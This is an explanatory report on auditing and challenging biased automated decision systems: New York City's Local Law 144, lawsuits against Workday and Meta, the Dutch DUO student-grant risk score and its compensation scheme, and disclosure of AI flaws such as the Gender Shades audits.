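New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission tests of their hiring software and publish the results. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was one of the first in the United States to regulate AI in hiring. It was meant to save job applicants from having to investigate the software themselves, as Global Witness did when it bought advertisements to learn how Facebook's algorithm treated men and women. Few employers have published a test, and in 2025 state auditors concluded that the city was missing likely violations even in documents that were public online. Applicants and employees can also sue, which gives them a chance to demand a company's records. Lawsuits against Workday and Meta are under way, but neither has produced a finding about the software yet.

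### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The employer must also notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and tell candidates they can request a different selection process or a reasonable accommodation.

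Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, an employer that broke the law for 77 days could owe more than the $115,054 Meta paid over its housing ads.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and takes complaints online. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* says that people can report an employer for using a tool without an audit, not posting the audit summary, or not giving notice, but it does not list bias as a breach they can report. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law does not require employers to act on audit results, and that a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the ban on discrimination. An applicant who suspects that a tool marks down Black candidates can therefore complain to DCWP about a missing audit, summary or notice, but has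 to take a discrimination complaint elsewhere.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

These duties apply only to software that is an "automated employment decision tool". The law limits that term to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

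A hypothetical chain of shops ranks applicants by a weighted total: 40% for a software score, 35% for an interview and 25% for references. The law applies because the software score has the largest weight. If the chain raises the interview to 41% and cuts references to 19%, it can argue that the law no longer requires an audit or notice, even though the software works exactly as before.

The chain decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and applicants can't see how much weight it gives the software's output. An applicant who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether it uses no such software, uses software that it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 13 audit reports and 13 notices in a 2024 search. They called the problem "null compliance" because they couldn't tell from a missing document whether an employer had failed to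 comply. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of covered software while the city was writing the rules.

An employer unsure whether the law covers its tool also has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Publishing an audit costs money and may give evidence to someone who wants to sue for discrimination, while not publishing one is risky only if DCWP asks why.

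### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in a published audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Gerchick and colleagues give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

Men: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, so the impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

Women: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

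The usual benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly four-fifths. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio neither proves unlawful discrimination nor rules it out.

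Local Law 144 requires an impact ratio calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this particular law. Early news reports gave a different impression. One said companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

Some tools score each applicant and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, which may have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published impact ratio for women is 0.92. It is still 0.92 if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and five women, even though women then get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

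### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Auditors can calculate a ratio only for people whose race or sex they know, and many applicants don't give this information. The law requires the audit to include the number of people left out for this reason, but not how the tool treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these people could make. If x applicants have no recorded sex, and all of them might be women, the true selection rate for women lies between two limits:

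women selected ÷ (women who applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (women selected + x) ÷ (women who applied + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected everyone whose sex is not recorded, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the men's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom the tool selected 50, and 100 women, of whom it selected 45. The published ratio is 0.9. A footnote adds that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the women's ratio depends on who those 50 people were:

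| Who the 50 applicants were | Women selected | Women who applied | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Half were women, all rejected | 45 | 125 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| All were women, all rejected | 45 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All were women, all selected | 95 | 150 | 0.63 | 1.27 |

Gerchick and colleagues concede that the extreme cases are unlikely, but when an audit reports a ratio of 0.9, the true ratio could still be well below four-fifths, or the tool could be biased in favour of women.

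In 83% of the real audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than the auditor had data on. On the harshest assumption, that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share falls to 28%.

### What 116 audits contained

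Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection kept no public list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved a copy.

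Researchers found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had one. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap somewhat, because not all tracking software ranks people, not every company hires in New York, and the researchers say they probably missed some audits. But those reasons seem unlikely to account for nearly all of the roughly 490 other companies.

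In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of 386 ratios exceeded 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one places it in the 53%. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often fell below that threshold.

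Some of the data behind the ratios was worthless. The law allows auditors to use test data when they don't have enough data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated fake scores with a random-number function, so an applicant could learn nothing about the tool from them. In another case, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

An auditor using real hiring data may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. DCI Consulting Group did the audits of HireVue's tools posted on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and the four seem to share some of the same underlying results. Readers can't tell from such an audit how Pfizer's use of the tool affects Black applicants.

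More than half the audits made a more basic error, reporting at least one impact ratio above 1. This is impossible under the legal definition, which compares each group with the most-selected one. The legally required date on which the employer first used the tool was missing from 86% of the audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. They kept the worst examples in an "auditing hall of shame".

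Their ten recommendations are for future laws. Employers would file each audit with the regulator, which would post them all on one public page. Old audits would stay online, and all would be machine-readable. Auditors would get more access to the tools and would check for bias by age, disability and pregnancy as well as race and sex. They would report how applicants with missing data fared, use the cut-offs that employers apply in practice, and follow published guidelines before declaring a result. Employers would disclose who reviews the findings and decides what to change. They would also have to register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the regulator would have to penalise those who didn't.

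Registration would probably help outsiders the most. DCWP or a job applicant could look an employer up, and using a tool without registering it would be an evident breach. But an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register it either, so the law's definition of a covered tool would need to change too. Gerchick and colleagues list the definition among the problems they do not solve, and say that their recommendations are probably insufficient even together. They also do not cover how to license auditors, which California's auditor register, discussed later, is meant to address.

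### How the city looked for breaches

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the enforcement was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received "very few", according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers might have been obeying the law, applicants might not have known about it, or complaints might have been getting lost. To check the last possibility, the Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's helpline, and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the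 law. The online instructions did not explain how to complain about a hiring tool either.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, which concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had a written workbook for such investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office. It used neither in its review, though they might have helped it find the possible breaches.

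The choice of companies may matter more than the miscount. DCWP took the 32 from lists of companies with audits online, published by two outside organizations, Cornell University and the ACLU. A review based on such lists can't catch an employer that has published nothing. The Comptroller's staff instead read federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints to find companies that made or used hiring tools and might fall under the law.

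DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is fair, since the city asked an agency with little technical expertise to enforce a highly technical law. The claim about non-compliance is weak because DCWP had little evidence of any kind. Most of the test complaints never reached it, and its own review covered only employers that had published audits.

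The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, closer review of audits, checks that employers renew them annually, and more use of the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a way to find breaches without a complaint, or commit to investigating all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some. These refusals leave the main gap open, because a better helpline does little for applicants who don't know that a tool exists.

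In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers that they might face a new phase of strict enforcement. In August, Cunningham and Witt still wrote that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the recommendations, and they reported no new action against any employer. Both firms advise employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under this law. All of them therefore have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but none of them cited a fine.

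Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, adopts New York City's idea of notice but not its compulsory audit. When deciding a discrimination claim, courts there may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, though the state has postponed its detailed rules on telling employees about the AI. An employer can comply with New York City's law while using a biased tool. Illinois's approach avoids this, but someone still has to prove the discriminatory effect.

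### Suing the company instead

If an American lawsuit reaches discovery, the claimant can get records that a complaint to DCWP would not produce. At that stage, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses.

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). A Local Law 144 audit would not have examined age or disability, two of his three grounds.

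Mobley is also suing the developer, whereas New York City's law places duties on employers. Suing the developer lets him combine his rejections in one case. If its software rejected him at 100 employers, he would otherwise have to bring 100 cases, each with one rejection as evidence.

Workday denies the allegations and has argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" for a company based in California. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the software discriminates, which remains unresolved three years after Mobley sued.

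The 26 employees who sued Meta on 13 July 2026 have faced more obstacles. All had taken medical, parental or other protected leave and were among the roughly 8,000 people Meta had decided to lay off. Although they worked at Meta, they had no more say in how it used its software than a job applicant would.

The employees allege that Meta scored and ranked them with several AI systems, including one that drew on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, and another that tracked how much each person used AI. People on leave type nothing and use no AI, so the employees claim that their scores fell and that this put them on the layoff list. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, quote Meta's answer that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Local Law 144 would not have helped them even if DCWP had enforced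 it perfectly, because it covers hiring and promotion, not dismissal.

Meta supported its answer with a sworn declaration from one of its human resources directors. She stated that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off by neutral criteria such as job level, location, tenure and past performance ratings, according to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*. This does not fully answer the claim, because people can make the final choice and still rely on ratings that software helped to produce. The employees allege that AI fed into the performance reviews. Meta denies basing either the reviews or the layoffs on AI usage.

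Within the week, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He accepted that the case raised "serious questions", but wrote that the employees could not show how Meta had made its choices because "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (quoted in Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, 2026). He considered himself bound to accept Meta's account because the employees had no evidence to rebut it, according to the full Reuters article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The employees' lawyers publicly asked current and former staff for information.

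The Dutch equality body had faced a similar imbalance and reached the opposite result. Once Global Witness's figures made discrimination plausible, Meta had to disprove it, and failed. The comparison is a little unfair to Orrick, who was deciding on an emergency order before anyone's account had been tested in discovery. Global Witness also had audience figures, while the employees had only their own cases and their suspicions about the software. But the employees could not have run a similar test, because outsiders cannot pay to put test cases through a company's layoff process.

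Orrick worried most about four employees on work visas that Meta sponsors, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to file a further declaration before he decided whether to protect them. Money could later compensate for the other losses, such as pay and health insurance.

Like most American workers, the employees had agreed to settle disputes with their employer through private arbitration, one person at a time. The agreement lets courts decide only requests for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, so the employees asked for one instead of damages, as FindLaw explains. Mobley doesn't face this limit because Workday has no agreement with the people who apply to its customers. An applicant who was never hired may therefore find it easier to sue over AI in open court than a longtime employee.

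According to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026), Meta opposed a longer-lasting injunction in August and argued that the employees could get everything they wanted in the arbitrations they had already begun. On 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get the injunction because the record did not persuade him that they would probably win. He does not appear to have issued a final ruling since. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that he thought arbitration was a better place for the dispute, and that the employees could pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs there. Arbitration is confidential, so if an auditor found that the software had penalised people for taking leave, the thousands of others Meta laid off might never hear of it.

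## The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk score to help choose which students to check for misuse of a grant for living away from home. The score did not include origin, yet in 2014 DUO selected students with a non-European background for checks at about six times the rate of students of Dutch origin. Lawyers and journalists revealed the pattern in June 2023. The education minister stopped the scoring immediately and apologised in March 2024. In November 2024 his successor decided to cancel all fines and repayment demands resulting from the checks, which affected about 10,000 people. Neither the rulings against Meta nor New York City's hiring law has produced a comparable result.

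### A score built from three facts

Some students claimed the grant without living at the address they had given, and DUO looked for them by scoring every recipient. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

Risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 120 for students aged 15 to 18 who shared their parents' postcode to 5 for students aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 kilometres from their parents. The adjustment could add as many as 30 points when DUO's record of a student's age did not match the municipality's.

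Two 19-year-olds who each live six kilometres from their parents would both get 65 points. With no further adjustment, the one on a low-level vocational course would score 1.2 × 65 = 78 and the one at university would score 0.8 × 65 = 52. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, so only the vocational student would be classed as high risk.

DUO staff made the final choice of whom to check. They went through the list region by region, starting with the highest scores, and looked at each student's living situation. An outside firm then visited the address or made enquiries in the neighbourhood. DUO read the firm's report and decided whether to reclaim the grant, sometimes adding a fine.

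The checks did not use machine learning, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit did not count them as AI in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). But a learned model can disadvantage a group in the same way, and in this case anyone can follow the arithmetic.

### How neutral facts tracked origin

Two of the three criteria, type of education and distance from parents, were proxies, meaning that they looked neutral but correlated with a protected characteristic. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, against 13.2% at university, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Of recipients who lived within a kilometre of their parents (but not in the same postcode), 42.1% had such a background, against 11.1% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Because DUO gave extra points for vocational education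 and for living near home, students with a non-European background were more likely to get them, even though DUO did not know students' backgrounds.

The age criterion partly offset the effect of the other two, because the score favoured older students, and recipients aged 25 and over were more likely to have a non-European background.

### The lawyers' count

In June 2023, the investigative platform Investico, the broadcast programme NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency reported on lawyers' clients who had been accused of misusing the student grant. Of these 376 clients, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. The journalists had surveyed more than 80 lawyers, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*.

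The count was crude because it covered only students who had hired a lawyer, so it could not show how many people of each origin DUO had checked. Perhaps students of Dutch origin more often paid without hiring a lawyer. But official figures later showed an imbalance in the same direction. In each of the four years examined, 79–85% of the students who formally objected to DUO's decisions had a non-European background.

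The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, wrote to parliament on the day of publication and called the figure "an especially worrying signal", as Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reported. MPs from the Socialist Party sent him a long list of questions. Dijkgraaf stopped the risk scoring and had DUO check a random sample of students instead. He later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that he had ordered an outside investigation partly because the house had asked for one.

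### Two investigations and an apology

The ministry hired the consultancy PwC, and DUO, which was itself under review, hired Algorithm Audit. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether it had received all the relevant documents, but its findings were still unfavourable to DUO. Parliament received both reports on 1 March 2024.

PwC had no data on individual students' origin, so it used migration statistics by postcode. It found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants from neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than the applicants' risk scores would explain. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that PwC attributed part of the discrimination to how DUO's civil servants chose whom to examine.

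Algorithm Audit tested whether the criteria predicted misuse. DUO had checked random samples of students and found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. Its targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. A targeted check was therefore about ten times as likely to find misuse as a random one, which is the best argument for DUO's method.

But those rates reflect DUO's whole selection process, including its staff's decisions, so they do not show that each criterion predicted misuse. In the random samples, Algorithm Audit found no adequate link between age and misuse. It found a link between education and misuse in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance predicted misuse, but only for some of the distance bands DUO used.

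DUO also counted students' distance from their parents twice. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. This is probably because staff had instructions to look for students registered close to their parents, even though living close had already raised those students' scores.

Dijkgraaf and DUO's director-general apologised on the day the reports came out. Dijkgraaf concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, although nobody yet had figures on the students' origins. The evidence at that point rested on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

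### Measuring bias with grouped figures

DUO did not record students' origin, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has data on where residents and their parents were born. DUO sent it data on more than 300,000 grant recipients, and on 6 May 2024 the office returned counts for 1,401 groups. One group might be university students aged 19 or 20, and another might be students whom DUO had labelled high risk and selected for a check. For each group, the office counted the students of Dutch origin, those with another European background and those with a non-European background. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld very small groups, so neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit could look up a particular student's origin.

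A student counted as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. Students whose only foreign-born relatives were grandparents counted as Dutch.

In 2014 there were 248,650 recipients, of whom 22.0% had a non-European background. DUO selected 2,810 for a check, and 63.2% of those had one. That is enough to compare the selection rates:

Non-European background: 1,776 selected ÷ 54,703 recipients = 3.25%

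Everyone else: 1,034 selected ÷ 193,947 recipients = 0.53%

Ratio: 3.25 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 6.1

Algorithm Audit's own figure is 6.2 because it compares non-European students only with students of Dutch origin, leaving out other Europeans. A breakdown elsewhere in its report adds up to 3,180 selected students rather than 2,810, probably because some visits never took place. Using the higher total barely changes the ratio.

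The grouped figures also show where the gap arose. Each number below is the chance for students with a non-European background divided by the chance for students of Dutch origin:

| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| DUO's score labelled the student high risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
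| Staff selected the student, among those labelled low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In 2014 the score doubled the chance of a high-risk label, and the staff's choices then roughly tripled the gap. In 2019 the score alone produced no overall disadvantage. By then nearly all new grants went to vocational students, and many students with a non-European background had a score of zero because DUO did not know their parents' address. The disadvantage that year came from the manual selection, so the algorithm was only part of the problem.

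Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials had discriminated on purpose. The instructions given to staff may have been enough to cause the bias. For example, staff were told not to send inspectors to student houses, and they looked for students registered with relatives. But how the bias arose at this stage was outside the audit's scope.

Few auditors can get help from a national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tried a method that needs no data on origin. Their software grouped the 2014 recipients by education, age and distance, then repeatedly split the cluster in which the high-risk labels varied most, ending with three clusters. In one, half the students had a high-risk label, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The researchers then used the official figures to estimate that 41% of the students in that cluster had a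 non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because the software sorted students by the same three facts that DUO had used to score them, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near home had high scores. The researchers still needed help from Statistics Netherlands to learn who those students were, and they recommend the method only as a starting point for human experts.

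### What the ratio says about one student

In 2014, DUO selected 1,776 students with a non-European background for checks. That was nearly 1,500 more than the roughly 290 it would have selected at the rate for everyone else. These figures can't be used to identify which selections were the extra ones, or to determine whether a particular student lived at the address on the form.

They also do not settle whether one group misused the grant more than another. Of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to have misused it in 2014, 86.3% had a non-European background, but DUO had scrutinized that group much more closely. Algorithm Audit calls the result a magnifying-glass effect. Random checks would avoid the problem, but the two samples together contained only about 25 cases of misuse, too few to break down by origin.

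In 1,570 of the 2,810 cases, the visit was wrongly directed, and DUO accepted afterward that the student was entitled to the grant. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to have such a visit.

### From a group finding to 10,000 repayments

On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel district court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against a student unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had affected the choice of whom to visit. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. At least in this case, the student could get a fine cancelled without proving that they had lived at the right address, perhaps ten years earlier.

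Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, extended that reasoning to all students selected under the old process. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament of 11 November, he announced that DUO would reverse all the fines and repayment demands it had imposed on them between 2012 and June 2023. He expected this to cover about 10,000 people. Students who had lost the grant while staying registered at the address would receive the missing payments.

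The widely reported €61 million is the cost of the whole operation. Just over €47 million was for students, or about €4,700 each, and €14 million was for administration.

Bruins acknowledged that some of the money would go to people who had cheated, which he called socially undesirable, but DUO could no longer lawfully tell them apart from the others. He also accepted that the state had no objective justification for the indirect discrimination, since DUO had never based its selection on validated research or properly evaluated it.

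He did not wait for the Dutch data protection authority, which was still investigating how DUO had handled personal data in the checks. Algorithm Audit had expected the result in June.

### Why the state paid

Bruins expected to lose in court. About 80 cases were pending, and 23 people had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. A penalty normally becomes final if nobody appeals in time, but new facts can reopen it. He thought the investigations and the apology qualified as new facts. Fighting the cases would only have delayed the losses, and he noted that reversing all the penalties at once would also be cheaper. Without that weak legal position, good intentions might have produced a much narrower scheme.

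DUO's status as a public body also mattered. The minister was responsible for it and could order it to pay, whereas the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could only advise Meta. The minister also had to answer to a parliament that had already asked for an investigation and passed motions about the apology, the right to object and future algorithms. Bruins wrote that if he did nothing, students would have to go to court for their rights, and the government did not want to treat them that way. The cabinet had promised to restore trust in the state, so a long legal fight with students would have been awkward.

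DUO's records made payment practical. The agency had kept the scores, selections and visit outcomes, so Statistics Netherlands could measure the bias at each step. DUO also knew whom it had penalised and how much it had taken from them, whereas no such list exists for the women who missed Facebook's job ads.

### The case against calling it a success

The criteria had been public since 2012. Ministers had described them in letters to parliament, and they appeared in court rulings from 2013 and 2014. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that MPs, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO that these criteria might be biased. But two lawyers and a student had reported suspicions of ethnic profiling in the checks, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*. DUO had previously denied receiving any such reports. Bruins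 later conceded that the ministry and DUO had not done enough about early warnings.

DUO had one good opportunity to find the problem itself. In 2019, after a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents receiving childcare benefits, it checked whether its risk model discriminated directly. It correctly concluded that the model did not, but it seems never to have checked for indirect discrimination.

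Individual appeals did not expose the pattern either, although students won one in four of their court cases, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Judges sometimes criticised how inspectors had carried out visits, and DUO changed its guidelines in response. But each case concerned one student, and the bias became visible only when journalists added up the lawyers' clients. The minister then acted within days on a problem that had existed for more than a decade, and the checks might well have continued without the press.

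### Repayment in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Bruins told the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, that he needed to start on some requests before it approved his budget. He planned to transfer about €200,000 to the first group, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). At the average compensation amount, that would cover about 40 people.

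The main operation was slower. Rianne Letschert, a later education minister, wrote on 2 April 2026 that DUO had begun the first revisions and repayments in September 2025 and expected to finish in 2028 (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). On that schedule, someone DUO fined in 2012 could wait 16 years for repayment. She did not say how many students had received their money.

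Letschert also accepted that the state was liable for the harm the decisions had caused, beyond the money it had taken. She wrote that they had breached the ban on discrimination and the GDPR, and that the home visits had violated students' right to privacy. Many former students had reported mental health problems. She proposed these payments:

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
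| Visited, but not penalised | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited and penalised | 10,000 | €2,000 plus statutory interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited during trials in 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same amounts, if they come forward |

Students who accept the standard offer give up further claims. Those who choose an individual assessment must prove their losses, can no longer take the standard offer, and may receive less than €2,000. The government has reserved €4 million for independent legal help. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubted it could be objective about harm it had caused.

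Letschert expected the damages scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. If everyone in the first two groups took the standard offer, they would receive €26 million in total before interest, so administration could cost more than the payments most students are likely to get. She aimed to start after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030.

Two weeks after the letter, Boomsma (2026), in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, objected in parliament to the plan's €2,000 payments, but agreed that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserved compensation. As Bruins had already acknowledged, however, DUO cannot lawfully establish who those people are.

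Random checks replaced the risk score in 2023, but Bruins did not rule out a new risk-based system, because random checks find so little misuse. He promised to have independent experts test any new algorithm and to check its criteria for links with migration background before DUO used them. In April 2026 the ministry and DUO were still working on the new process.

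## Reporting flaws to AI developers

The students and campaigners in the earlier cases took their claims to the press, regulators and courts. An outsider can also report a flaw directly to the company that built the system. This requires no lawyer or legal standing, and the developer can change the system without waiting for an order. Audits of face analysis software in 2018 suggest that this can work when the developer knows the findings will be published. But more than a third of AI companies have no public channel for such reports, and the largest developers' reward programmes mostly cover security. Developers usually have no duty to answer reports of unfair treatment.

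### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

Suppose Zofia, a volunteer at a tenants' advice centre in Bristol, notices that a popular chatbot gives worse advice in Polish than in English. When a tenant asks in English about a landlord who won't return a deposit, the chatbot usually mentions the free service that settles such disputes. When a tenant asks in Polish, it usually just suggests talking to the landlord again.

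This is a flaw as *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term, which covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as a Polish tenant giving up on £900 because she never heard of the free service. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "Hazard" is the word safety engineers use, while security specialists call the same thing a vulnerability, usually when they mean threats to software. As far as Zofia knows, nobody has lost any money yet, so she has found a hazard.

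The definition includes unwritten policies, so Zofia can report the chatbot even if the developer never promised equally good advice in Polish. But the developer can just as easily reply that it has no such policy.

### Private notice, a deadline, then publication

Security researchers normally report software flaws by coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, gives it a deadline to fix the problem, and then publishes. The secrecy is meant to keep criminals from learning about the flaw and using it, and the deadline is meant to keep the company from ignoring the report indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders has greatly sped up companies' software fixes.

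This procedure works less well for AI systems. A chatbot may give a bad answer to one user and a good one to the next, so the finder has to show how often the problem occurs. The developer may also change the model without telling users, and the finder may then be unable to reproduce the flaw. The same weakness often exists in several companies' models, so a fix by one company can leave the others exposed.

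### The face analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), that guess from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of the two existing photo collections the researchers examined. They assembled a more balanced collection from photos of members of parliament, 45% of them women and 46% darker-skinned. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

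The disclosure resembled the procedure for reporting security flaws. The three companies received the paper on 19 December 2017, with their names removed. Fifty-two days later, The New York Times reported the results and named the companies. Naming three competitors at once also gave each a reason not to be the last to fix its product.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, wanted to know whether the publicity had worked. In August 2018 they repeated the test on the same three companies and added two that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos. The auditors had not given any company the photos in the meantime. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the group each system got wrong most often and the group it got wrong least often:

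| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. IBM claimed an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence.

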